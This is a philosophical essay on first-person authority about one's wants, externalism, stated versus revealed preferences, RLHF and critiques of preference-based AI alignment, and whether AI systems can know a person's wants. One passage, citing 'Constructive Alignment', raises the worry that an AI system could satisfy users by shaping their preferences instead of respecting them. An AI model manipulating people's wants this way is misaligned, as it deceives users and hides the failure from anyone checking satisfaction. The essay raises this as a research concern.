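Davidson objects that to call such authority a convention is only to repeat that it exists. He illustrates the problem with a story from Richard Rorty, in which people at first ascribed attitudes to themselves by observing their own behaviour, as they did with everyone else. They then noticed that they could do this without observation, and that the resulting reports explained what people did better than other people's guesses, so they made it a rule to defer to these reports. Davidson asks why anyone should think that the two kinds of ascription are about the same thing. If a waiter judges from a diner's behaviour that she wants soup, and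 the diner says on no basis that she wants it, they might be using "want" in different senses.

A defender of the practice can answer that the two uses usually agree. A diner who says she wants soup usually eats it when it comes, and sends the dish back if she is brought fish instead. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the practice depend on people being right fairly often about what they want. If what diners said had no connection with what they ate or sent back, waiters would have no reason to ask them.

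### What critical reasoning requires

Burge agrees that people may rely on their self-ascriptions by default, but he doesn't think that convention gives them this right. He calls it an entitlement. Begby, in a review of Burge's *Cognition through Understanding*, explains that a person can be entitled to a belief without being able to cite reasons for it, as a small child is when she sees a ball and believes that it is there. Larkin, in *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, reconstructs the argument that Burge gave in 1996 for an entitlement to judgments about one's own attitudes. In outline:

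1. Critical reasoning, in which a person assesses her reasons as reasons, requires her to make judgments about her own attitudes.
2. Critical reasoning is a way of following the norms of reason.
3. People are entitled to the judgments they need in order to follow those norms.
4. So people are entitled to judgments about their own attitudes.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take a job in another city. She asks how much she wants to stay near her father and whether that is a good reason to refuse the job. If she had no right to believe that she wants to stay near him, weighing this want against her other wants could not make her decision more reasonable.

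Burge adds that such judgments must be immune to brute error, meaning error that occurs when nothing has malfunctioned. If the woman concludes that her wish to stay is merely a fear of change, she immediately has some reason to revise it. Burge argues that she wouldn't immediately have that reason if she knew about the wish only by something like observation. Larkin takes him to mean that she would first need some assurance that she had observed the wish correctly.

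Burge holds that the entitlement survives a slow switch, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* says it may not be obvious why. *Externalism and Authoritative Self-Knowledge* (1998) attributes to him the argument that externalism is a metaphysical thesis while authority is a matter of knowledge, so the two need not conflict. This argument is inadequate, because what makes a coin worth ten cents is also a metaphysical matter, and it can easily affect whether someone knows what the coin is worth.

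Begby reports a better reason, the familiar one that a switch changes a thought and the judgment about it together. But this doesn't protect reports of standing desires. If the woman with the brooch names the wrong stones, her mind may still be working well, so her mistake would be a brute error. She might still be entitled to her judgment, as people are when a hidden mirror misleads them about where an apple is. But she would lose the immunity to brute error that Burge thought critical reasoning required.

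Larkin thinks the argument proves too much. Suppose a woman's reasoning works only if her judgment that she believes there is a table in front of her is true. Her reasoning then requires the belief as well as the judgment, so Burge's principle would entitle her to believe the table is there without looking. Burge could reply that critical reasoning doesn't require anyone to believe in a table, but it doesn't require any particular judgment about one's wants either. If the principle covers only what all critical reasoning requires, it gives people a general right to judge their own attitudes but doesn't settle whether the woman may rely on her judgment about her father.

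Christopher Peacocke has raised another difficulty for Burge, who says that people are entitled to their self-ascriptions because critical reasoning depends on them. It seems at least as plausible that critical reasoning can depend on self-ascriptions because people are already entitled to them. An accountant needs correct figures to do her job, but this doesn't entitle her to trust whatever ledger is on her desk. Similarly, the woman's need to know what she wants doesn't explain why she is entitled to trust her beliefs about it. Something else would have to explain that, perhaps the causal process that Gibbons described.

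### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran's explanation of authority starts from the fact that a person can sometimes change what she believes or wants by thinking about it, whereas a witness to an accident can't change what happened that way. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Moran (2004) distinguishes theoretical questions about oneself from deliberative ones. Someone who asks "What was I about to do?" is trying to discover an intention she already had, so her question is theoretical. If she asks "What am I going to do now?", her question is deliberative, because she answers it by deciding.

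"Do I want to learn Italian?" can be a question of either kind. The woman might search her memory for signs of enthusiasm, or she might consider whether Italian is worth the trouble and make up her mind. Moran's argument is mainly about belief, but it can be put more generally:

1. People often answer a question about their own attitude by considering its object. Asked whether she believes it will rain, a person thinks about the weather.
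2. This would make no sense unless her reasons concerning the weather determined what she believed about it.
3. Someone who is making up her mind may assume that they do, because it is up to her to reach a conclusion.
4. So she can say what her attitude is without any evidence about herself, and nobody else can say it for her in the same way.

Byrne also thinks that people look outward to learn what they want, but he treats this as an inference that usually gives the right answer. On Moran's account, the woman who makes up her mind takes responsibility for what she wants. If she tells her husband that she wants to learn Italian and never opens the textbook he buys her, he can complain that she let him down, not just that she misinformed him.

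The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related view of McGeer's, in which a person who says "I want to go to the beach" commits herself to acting accordingly, for example by going when she has the chance, or else to telling people she has changed her mind. So she can be good at predicting her own behaviour partly because she can make her predictions come true.

As with Byrne's method, a slow switch does little harm when a person makes up her mind on the spot. But if the woman with the brooch decides in favour of the solicitor's "diamonds", she may come to want twin diamonds while keeping her old want. She may be committed to what she said even if it misdescribes what she wanted before. Davidson remarks that people are sometimes committed to positions without knowing it, and that this has nothing directly to do with what they meant.

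Some wants don't respond to deliberation. A smoker who is trying to give up has concluded that there is nothing to be said for having a cigarette. If she answered "Do you want one?" by asking herself whether a cigarette was worth having, she would say no. But she wants one badly, and she knows this without observing her own behavior. Marcus distinguishes appetites like this from desires that depend on judgments about what is good. He thinks people can use Moran's outward-looking method to learn about those desires, but not about their appetites.

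Moran doesn't claim that the method always works. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), he answers Jane Heal's objection that factors beyond our control largely form our minds. He agrees that people seldom reach their attitudes by explicit reasoning and insists only that they *can*, a capacity he calls "partial, fragile, and imperfect". Even the beliefs he forms by glancing round his kitchen, which he can't choose, normally depend on his having no reason to distrust his eyes. Cravings are much less responsive to reasons. The smoker may learn exactly how nicotine produced hers and still want a cigarette as much as before.

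However, Moran also says that the immediacy of self-knowledge, its outward-looking method and first-person authority occur only together, and only so far as a person's reasons determine her attitudes. The smoker seems to be a counterexample, because she knows her craving immediately but not by considering cigarettes. Moran could say that cravings are like itches, which people simply feel. But then "I'm dying for a cigarette" has some authority that his account doesn't explain, and so do reports of hunger and thirst, which are among the most common wants people mention to each other.

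Even where deliberation does affect a want, deciding is not the same as knowing. Normally a person knows something because her belief depends on how things are, as when she knows where her dog is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that philosophers who explain self-knowledge by agency have to show how control over an attitude provides knowledge of it. The woman might decide, for excellent reasons, in favour of learning Italian and find that she still doesn't want to. Moran thinks she is entitled to assume her reasons have determined her attitude. But she is entitled to assume this only if her reasons generally do determine her attitudes, which is partly a question for psychologists.

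### Being right and having the say

People who speak of a person's authority about her wants often mean both that she is likely to be right about what she wants and that she gets to decide which of her wants count as her own. Similarly, a botanist can be an authority *on* the plants in a garden, while the owner has authority *over* which of them stay.

The smoker can say that the cigarette isn't what she really wants without denying that she craves it. She is refusing to let the craving guide her plans, and perhaps asking her friends not to give her a cigarette if she begs for one later. Moran says that a person can take a kind of responsibility for an attitude she doesn't endorse by trying to manage it from outside, as someone might with a phobia. The smoker could do this by throwing away the packet. Scanlon distinguishes between when someone is morally responsible for a desire and what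 makes it fully her own. The smoker might be to blame for her craving, if she took up smoking against all advice, and still not regard it as hers in this sense.

Externalism bears only on whether a person is right about what she wants. Someone who has watched the man who wants a diamond necklace travel between the two planets may know better than he does which mineral he wants. But it is still up to him to decide whether the necklace matters more to him than saving for a house, or whether his wish for it is just vanity and he should ignore it. His surroundings may affect which mineral the want he endorses is for, but that doesn't entitle someone who knows more about minerals to decide for him.

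Even so, a person who was often wrong about her wants would get little benefit from having authority over them. If a garden owner who calls her lilacs "roses" tells the gardener to keep the roses and dig up everything else, she has every right to give that order, but she will lose the lilacs she meant to keep.

A slow switch rarely causes mistakes as bad as that. The necklace buyer's want and his report of it usually change together. Even if the woman with the brooch has the wrong stones in mind, she is right that she wants to leave her daughter a brooch. Mistakes about attitudes are more damaging. If Kate's therapist wrongly persuades her that she wants to leave her job, and she adopts this want as her own and hands in her notice, she has used her authority to support a want she doesn't have.

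McGeer's view suggests that people can correct some of these mistakes by acting on what they said. A woman who was wrong to say that she wanted to learn Italian may go to the classes because she said it, and come to want to learn. Her original statement was still false, but it had some value even though she was a poor judge of herself. A smoker is less likely to get rid of a craving by saying that she doesn't want to smoke.

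Having the say therefore requires some accuracy about one's wants, but much less than being the best judge of them does. Suppose the woman told her husband on Monday that she wanted to learn Italian and on Tuesday that she had never wanted to, and nothing she did or felt on either day matched what she said. He might still think that she ought to be the one to choose, but he couldn't respect her choice because she wouldn't have made one.

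## What a stated preference is evidence of

When a customer says "I want endive", a greengrocer usually has little more than her word to go on. He doesn't have to decide whether her authority comes from peculiar access, entitlement or social practice. He only has to put the right vegetable in the bag. Economists would call her remark a stated preference, meaning what a person says she wants or would choose, as opposed to what she actually chooses. To act on it, he needs answers to three questions:

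1. Does she want what her word names?
2. What does her word name?
3. Which actual things fall under it?

The customer is usually the best judge of whether she wants what her word names. She can be wrong, since she might be buying endive out of habit, and people in the choice-blindness experiments defended photographs they hadn't chosen. But the greengrocer met her a minute ago and has much less evidence of what she wants than she does.

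If externalism is right, a shopper who asks for "endive" has no special advantage in knowing what her word names, because that depends partly on the people she learned it from and the people she talks to now. Americans and Britons use the names "endive" and "chicory" the opposite way round. On Davidson's view she can hardly fail to know what she means by "endive", but the greengrocer can't tell from this whether she means what he does. The best judge of that is someone who knows both usages and something of her history. She and the greengrocer should both ask a botanist whether the leaves in a particular crate belong to that plant.

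Some internalists would say that the customer's word "endive" names whatever she had in mind. They can argue that anyone who accepts a correction is only adjusting her vocabulary to communicate better, as Segal could about Burge's patient. Jackman finds it implausible that people who defer are generally thinking about how to communicate.

### Wanting an elm without being able to recognize one

Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Suppose a man with the same trouble tells his wife, "I want an elm for the garden." He may be right about what he wants. He uses "elm" for the same kind of tree as foresters do, and he wants a tree of that kind, perhaps because his grandfather planted one. But at the nursery he points at a young beech and says, "I'll have that one."

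In this case, what the man said is better evidence of what he wants than what he chose. Economists have often treated choices as the better evidence. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the theory of revealed preference is meant to derive what a person prefers directly from what she chooses. Anyone who applied it to the tree in the man's car would conclude that he wanted a beech.

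The salesman can correct him by saying, "That's a beech." If the man puts it back, he was relying on other people to say what counts as an elm. The salesman needs no special insight into the man's mind to correct him, because the mistake was about trees. Jackman counts this as an advantage of externalism. Externalists can attribute people's mistakes about their own thoughts to ignorance of facts around them, whereas internalists often have no such fact to point to.

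Jackman notes that people also sometimes defer to the wrong person, either someone without expertise or an expert from another community. An American who has just arrived in London makes the second mistake if she lets a greengrocer correct her about "endive". He is right about British usage, but she goes home with the wrong plant and doesn't realize it.

Deferring to a stated preference also requires that the speaker know something about the thing they say they want. The diner who thought sweetbreads were buns didn't want what his word named, so he was wrong about what he wanted, the one subject on which a speaker is normally the best judge.

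### An invented example with numbers

A woman with an American accent walks into a London shop and says, "I want endive." Suppose the greengrocer gives a probability of 0.9 that she uses the word as Americans do, and 0.95 that she wants what her word names. If the two are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true wouldn't change the probability of the other, he can multiply probabilities to get the chance of each combination.

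| | She wants what her word names | She doesn't want what it names |
|---|---|---|
| She uses "endive" as Americans do | 0.855 | 0.045 |
| She uses "endive" as Britons do | 0.095 | 0.005 |

The chance that she wants the plant Americans call "endive" is therefore 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. (It could be as high as 0.86, because a woman who uses the word as Britons do, and doesn't want what it names, might happen to want the other plant.)

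Suppose he asks whether she really wants it, and she says she has been looking forward to it all day. Her answer might raise the chance that she wants what her word names from 0.95 to 0.99, and so the chance that she wants the American plant to 0.891. But the chance that her word names the American plant stays at 0.9, because a Briton looking forward to the other plant would have said the same thing. Even if he became certain that she wanted what her word named, the chance that she wanted the American plant would be only 0.9.

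If he instead asks where she learned the word, and she says she arrived from Ohio last week, the 0.9 might rise to 0.99 and the chance to about 0.94. Her answer isn't evidence about whether she is buying endive out of habit, so information of this kind can't raise the chance above 0.95. He has slightly more to gain from asking about the word, although most people would think of asking about her feelings first.

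The two probabilities are not always independent. If she emigrated thirty years ago, she may now use "endive" as her neighbours do, while her craving dates from Ohio and is for what the word used to name. Suppose the greengrocer puts the probability that she wants what her word names at 0.98 if she uses it as Americans do, but only 0.68 if she uses it as Britons do. The overall probability is still 0.95 (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68). But the chance that she wants the American plant is now at least 0.882, and could be as high as 0.914 if she is certain to want that plant whenever she uses the word as Britons do but doesn't want what it names. By asking where she learned the word, he would now also learn something about whether she wants what it names.

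He also has to find the plant. If his supplier labels the crates correctly 98 per cent of the time, the original 0.855 falls to about 0.84. A customer who can't tell the plants apart won't notice a labelling mistake.

### How far people's choices differ from what they say

Economists have measured how well people's statements predict what they do when money is at stake. A typical study compares what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when their offer is binding. Economists call the difference hypothetical bias.

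In 1964, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised a lottery that gives people a reason to say honestly how much they would pay for a product. Each participant names the most she would pay, and the researchers then draw a price at random. If her figure is at least as high as the price, she has to buy the product at that price, and otherwise she can't have it. If she names too high a figure, she may have to pay more than she wanted to, and if she names too low a figure, she may miss a price she would have been happy to pay.

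Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that had measured both stated and actual willingness to pay for the same product or service. On average, people overstated what they would pay by 21 per cent. The gap was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods, which people tend to research before buying.

Other estimates are higher, particularly for public goods such as environmental protection. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) found in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* that the median ratio of stated to actual value in 28 studies was 1.35, with a few ratios far higher. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* used 462 observations from 87 studies and found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Identifying the impact of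 hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* that one earlier meta-analysis put the overstatement at 200 per cent, but that several recent experiments found no statistically significant difference between real and hypothetical stakes.

Researchers have tried to reduce the gap by telling people about it before they answer, a method called cheap talk. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, looked closely at twelve studies of this method. Three found that it worked, and four had mixed results. Stressing that honest answers matter may work better. Quality Assurance Magazine, in *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, reported on a meta-analysis in which this cut the gap by 95 per cent.

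All these gaps concern how much people want what their words name, compared with other things they could buy. The product is the same whether or not participants have to pay, so any misunderstanding about what it is should affect the stated and actual payments in much the same way and mostly cancel out. An American who had the wrong idea of what a London shop meant by "endive" might say she would pay £2 for it and then pay exactly £2. An economist would record no hypothetical bias, even though the American had bought the wrong plant. A small gap is therefore no evidence that anyone has understood what people want.

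Even a large gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay needn't mean that they are wrong about their wants. Schmidt and Bijmolt point out that a budget limits only actual payments, which may be why the gap is larger for expensive products. Someone can want a £3,000 bicycle as much as she says and not have £3,000. Others may name a low figure on purpose, hoping to keep the price down.

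In general, neither words nor choices are better evidence of what people want. A greengrocer deciding how much endive to order for next week should look at what people bought, not what they said they would buy. A woman deciding what kind of tree to plant for her husband's birthday should go by what he said.

### Training AI systems on comparisons

Developers of AI systems use people's stated preferences on a large scale. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which in outline works as follows:

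1. A language model produces two answers to the same request, and an annotator says which is better. Annotators do this for a great many pairs.
2. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score, so that the answers annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
3. They then train the language model to produce answers that get high scores.

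The second step needs an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they value. The usual one, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, is that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected value to the person and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. For two answers A and B, this gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B)))).

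If β is 0, she chooses between A and B at random. If β is 1 and A is worth 2 units more to her than B, she chooses A about 88 per cent of the time. When β is large, she almost always chooses the answer she values more. Direct preference optimization, a more recent method, doesn't use a separate reward model but still treats people's preferences as the product of a value function of this kind.

This assumption allows annotators to make mistakes, but only random ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people also make systematic mistakes, for instance when the wording of a choice sways them. They cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a person's choices alone can't rule out that she is trying to get the *opposite* of what she wants, even if we favour the simplest explanation.

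The method also assumes that annotators and users mean the same thing by their words. Suppose a user asks for a salad recipe with endive, and American annotators prefer the answer that suits the plant they call "endive". The reward model will learn to favour that answer, and a user in London will get a recipe for the wrong vegetable. If some of the annotators are British, they will disagree with the Americans, but the data won't show that they disagree about a word rather than about food.

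In practice developers pool the choices of many annotators. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. So the annotators, without knowing it, are in effect voting on what "endive" means.

Finally, the method relies on annotators to recognize which answers have the quality they want. This assumption is the hardest to defend, because of deference. An annotator comparing two answers about arthritis may want the one that rheumatologists would call accurate, and she could correctly say that she wants it. But the developers have asked her to pick an answer, which puts her in the same position as the man at the nursery. If the wrong answer is better written, she may well choose it, and the reward model learns from her choice, not from what she would have said she wanted. Hiring rheumatologists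 would help with arthritis, but no developer could do this for every subject.

Annotators don't usually have to live with the answers they choose, so their answers might show something like hypothetical bias too. The economists' figures don't show how much, because they are about prices. If people overstated the value of everything by a fifth, they would still rank things in the right order. Fitzgerald makes a related point about experiments that test the effect of a change, such as adding a sustainability label to a food product. How much people overstate value on average has no general connection with how much they overstate the difference the label makes. When he reanalysed three experiments, the two biases sometimes went in opposite directions.

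Choosing between alternatives is not obviously more accurate than answering directly, either. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the bias was about 10 percentage points higher when researchers inferred what people would pay from hypothetical choices between products than when they asked them directly. Many market researchers had expected choices to be more accurate because choosing is more like shopping.

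### The case against preferences as the target

AI alignment is the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that most work on it is "preferentist". It treats people as roughly maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences and takes this as the standard of rationality. An AI system is then aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences, and with many people if it satisfies some aggregate of theirs. Their case against making preferences the target is roughly this:

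1. A preference only ranks one option above another. It doesn't include the person's reasons.
2. People construct their preferences from values such as honesty, health and beauty, which they weigh differently in different situations. Sometimes they can't weigh them at all.
3. So a person's preferences in one situation are a poor guide to what she would want in another, and they may conflict or change over time.
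4. An AI assistant that helps someone with many things over many years therefore has no single set of preferences to satisfy.
5. It should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake in the matter should negotiate.

One example of values that people can't weigh against each other is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without being indifferent, since a slightly higher salary in one place wouldn't make them prefer it.

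If a customer at the greengrocer's silently takes the bunch on the left, she might want that kind of plant, the fresher bunch, or the cheaper one. Her choice fits all of these wants, but they will lead to different choices next week, when the prices have changed. If she had said "I want endive", the greengrocer would have known more about what she wanted, despite his doubts about the word. A comparison between options leaves out the concept under which a person wants something, which is the part of her want that externalism is about.

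Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that most annotators' choices in RLHF are not reports of what they want. Developers ask, for example, how well an answer follows the instructions, and annotators respond with what the paper calls "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. A dog show judge can likewise rank a poodle first without wanting to own one. If this is right, it hardly matters whether annotators know their own wants. They need to understand "helpful" and "harmless" as the developers do and to tell which answers fit those words, and they have no first-person authority on either question.

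When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to weigh quality against cost, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a reward model can represent this trade-off well enough. They also accept that an assistant has to learn what each user prefers, but they object to treating those preferences as the standard it has to meet.

A defender of preferences could reply that AI systems should satisfy people's *informed* preferences, the ones they would have if they knew more. This deals well with deference. The man at the nursery would not choose the beech if he knew what it was, so his informed preference agrees with what he said. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a partial solution. It works when a person's preferences change because she has learned something, but not when they drift or adapt to oppressive conditions, because her later preferences are then no better informed than her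 earlier ones.

However, the standards of a good assistant have a similar problem. They require an assistant to let a person's values change in acceptable ways, without manipulating the person. Somebody has to decide which changes are acceptable, and the paper leaves that to society. A defender of preferences might fairly ask how society would decide this without consulting what people prefer.

### Work since 2024

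Most of the more recent work accepts the criticism but disagrees about what should replace preferences. IEAI (2026), a research institute at the Technical University of Munich, says that most AI systems deployed at scale are still built on the assumption that matching people's preferences means matching their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this assumption to revealed preference theory in economics and criticizes current methods for treating preferences as uniform and unchanging.

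*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that developers collect annotators' judgments for training only once, and the model doesn't update when people or their circumstances change. This could apply to the meanings of words as well as to norms. If doctors began to use "arthritis" for ailments of the muscles, a model trained on older comparisons would keep using it in the old sense. That would suit the patient who wrote his will years ago, but not a patient who learned the word last month.

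*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a problem that better data wouldn't solve. People form some of their preferences while using an AI system, so the system could satisfy them either by respecting what they want or by shaping it. Someone who checked only whether people got what they said they wanted couldn't tell which had happened. A greengrocer who persuaded customers that they had asked for whatever he gave them could satisfy them as well as one who filled their orders correctly, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that this persuasion might be easier than it sounds.

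Several papers propose other targets for alignment. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) holds that AI systems should approximate the agreements that the people affected would reach, using quicker methods when working out the full agreement would take too long. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends starting from axioms that most people would accept rather than from the preferences researchers observe. One such axiom rules out preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Checking for such cycles would identify some confused annotators, but it wouldn't show which plant a customer means by "endive", since her preferences can be consistent either way.

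*Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, also rejects preferentism but disagrees with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues about what is wrong with it. It argues that the problem is less that preferences describe values badly than that coherent and locally legitimate preferences often harm society. Negotiation wouldn't solve this, because people with unacceptable values would be among the negotiators, so the paper calls for minimum standards that no preference can override. This objection to giving people what they want would still apply if everyone knew exactly what they wanted.

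Whichever target developers choose, they have to describe it in words such as "harmless", "fair" or "helpful", which different communities may use differently. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that researchers who leave such terms undefined can hide whose judgments they are relying on and make local standards look universal. It adds that defining the terms won't settle which standards an AI system ought to follow. So if developers replace preferences with norms, it matters less whether annotators know what they want, and more what their words refer to.

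Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant is aware of what it doesn't know about a person's preferences and doesn't assume that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. Such an assistant would ask an American in London which plant she meant by "endive" before ordering it. She might not be able to say, in which case it could ask where she had last eaten it.

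## Whether an AI system could know a person's wants better than the person

An assistant that had handled the American's shopping for thirty years wouldn't need to ask where she had last eaten endive, because it would have the receipts. People might say that such a system knew what she wanted better than she did. They could mean any of three things:

1. The system knows more about the thing she wants, such as which crate holds endive.
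2. It knows which of two contents her word "endive" expresses, because it has a record of where and how she has used the word.
3. It predicts more accurately than she can what she will choose, or what she will endorse once she has thought about it.

Externalism supports the claims about the thing and about the word, though less strongly than one might expect. It has no bearing on the claim about prediction.

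### Knowing about the thing and knowing about the word

The man at the nursery wanted an elm but pointed at a beech. A system that could identify trees from photographs would know which saplings would give him what he wanted, even though he wouldn't. If externalism is right, this situation is common, because people often want gold, elms or cures for arthritis while relying on others to say what qualifies.

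But the system's advantage here is its knowledge of trees, which it would have even if it had never met him. To conclude that a particular sapling would satisfy him, it also has to know that he wants an elm, and it knows that because he told it.

An externalist might object that the man's desire depends partly on trees, so anyone who knows more about trees knows more about the desire. In one sense this is true. If a woman wants the thief who took her bicycle to go to prison, a detective who has matched the fingerprints knows who she wants in prison, and she doesn't. But he learned this by examining a bicycle shed, and nobody would say he had discovered something about her mind.

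The claim about the word concerns her mind, because it is about which plant she wants. Suppose the American now has two concepts that she expresses with "endive", one from Ohio and one from London. She can't tell by reflection alone which plant she is craving tonight. A system with records of her day might find that she first mentioned the craving just after looking at photographs of her parents' garden. Gibbons thinks a thought's history helps determine what it is about, and other people can investigate that history. So externalists who agree with him should accept that someone else could be better placed than she is to tell which plant she wants.

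This may give the system only a small advantage. She already knows a good deal of her own history, so the system may only have to remind her of it. The records also need interpreting. Receipts show what she bought, but not whether her London concept has replaced the old one, and philosophers disagree about what would settle that. Most of her wants have no lookalike nearby to confuse them with. Anyone who agrees with Woodling will also say that the system has learned how her neighbours would understand her, not what she wants.

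Predicting what a person will do is a separate ability from knowing what she wants. Oscar and his twin make the same movements, although one wants water and the other wants twin water, so a system could predict everything both men did without knowing which liquid either wanted. Conversely, a historian of English could know which plant the American's word names without knowing whether she will buy it. Only tests can show whether a system predicts a person's choices better than she does.

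### Whether the system means the same by "endive"

To know that she wants endive, a system has to be able to represent endive in some way. Philosophers dispute whether a language model's words are about anything at all. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, use externalism to argue that AI outputs can have content. In outline:

1. Externalism is true of people's words, so a person can refer to things she knows almost nothing about.
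2. Externalist theories describe this dependence in terms that suit human beings, for example by mentioning a speaker's intentions. Those details aren't essential, and a theory of AI content should leave them out.
3. What remains is a causal relation. A system's term can denote whatever was the main source of the information that the system associates with that term from its training.
4. AI systems can stand in this relation to things in the world.
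5. So their outputs can have content, whether or not the systems have beliefs or intentions.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. They imagine Luke, who has heard of the mathematician Peano only from one false sentence, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he still says something false about Peano, because he got the name from people who use it for Peano. A language model also gets its words from text with a history of use.

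The main objection is that deferring to other people takes an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, quote Saul Kripke's point that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. He has to intend to use the name as the people he heard it from do. They argue as follows:

1. Most expressions can mean several things, and the speaker's intentions settle which of them she means. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", she is talking about a car if she is speaking British English and about footwear if she is speaking Canadian English.
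2. These intentions needn't be conscious, but the speaker must have concepts that explain why she uses the words she does.
3. Language models learn to predict the next fragment of text, and nothing in this process gives them such concepts.
4. So what they produce has no meaning, although readers naturally give it one.

Part of their case for the third step seems weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether the text is about mammals or cricket. That is true of the code that enters the model, but later layers combine each word with the words around it, so the two uses produce different internal states. Having different states for the two uses is still not the same as intending one of them.

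Another argument by Hattiangadi and Schoubye may help the externalist. They imagine a community whose language has English grammar but entirely different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would plausibly end up with the same internal settings and produce the same outputs. They infer that models are not sensitive to whether their outputs are intelligible. But Oscar's brain would also have been the same if the lakes had contained XYZ instead of water, and externalists don't conclude that his word "water" is meaningless.

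Ambiguous words are a harder problem for Cappelen and Dever's causal account. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a model that tells a man named Muhammad his credit score. If a famous boxer is the main source of what the model associates with the name, the account implies that the output is about the boxer. Similarly, if Americans wrote most of the text about "endive", the system's word might name the American plant even in a conversation with a lifelong Londoner.

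A developer could try to avoid this by making the system defer to its user, so that it uses "endive" with whatever meaning she gives it. The system's statement "you want endive" would then have the same content as her own, whichever plant the word referred to. If she relied on botanists, the system would in effect rely on them too. But sharing her concept would not enable the system to pick out the right plant, just as having the concept doesn't enable her to. To fill the order, it would still need her history or a picture.

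If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the system doesn't know what the American wants, because it doesn't know anything. Its outputs could still be useful to her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people can learn from such outputs by interpreting them as if a competent speaker had written them. But this is risky for her, because she will read "endive" in her own sense and won't notice if the text that shaped the output was about the other plant.

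Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, also consider whether AI systems might have contents unlike any of ours. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that contributors to this debate have mostly left aside whether model outputs change the language of the people who read them. If every assistant in Britain used "endive" in the American sense, British usage might eventually follow, and British speakers would then have undergone a slow switch without leaving Britain.

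### Tests of simulated people

Evidence about prediction comes mainly from simulations of individuals. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later. In the original results, the simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85 per cent as often as people matched their own earlier answers.

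That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a simulation can match many answers without any information about the individual. In a revised version of the study, using the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, choosing the most common answer to each question was right 59.3 per cent of the time. Simulations given only a person's demographic details, such as age and party, scored 60.4 per cent. Interviews raised this to 69.4 per cent, and interviews combined with other survey answers raised it to 72.8 per cent. When asked again, participants gave the same answers 79.5 per cent of the time.

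Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much less encouraging results with digital twins, which are language models given one person's data so that they can answer new questions as that person would. Each twin was given the person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, economic preferences and other matters. An earlier test on this dataset, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) also describes, had found accuracy of about 72 per cent, or 88 per cent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. But that test had not compared the twins with simulations given only demographic details. Peng and colleagues made this comparison in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job.

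They measured accuracy as one minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The two studies' scores therefore can't be compared with each other, but each can be compared with its own baselines.

| What the prediction used | Park and colleagues: answers matched | Peng and colleagues: closeness of answers |
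|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.629 |
| Nothing about the individual | 59.3% | 0.734 |
| Demographic details only | 60.4% | 0.746 |
| The fullest personal data | 72.8% | 0.748 |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | not measured |

In Peng and colleagues' studies, giving AI twins more than 500 of a person's answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over giving them demographic details alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The full data helped slightly in showing how people differed from each other. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographic details alone.

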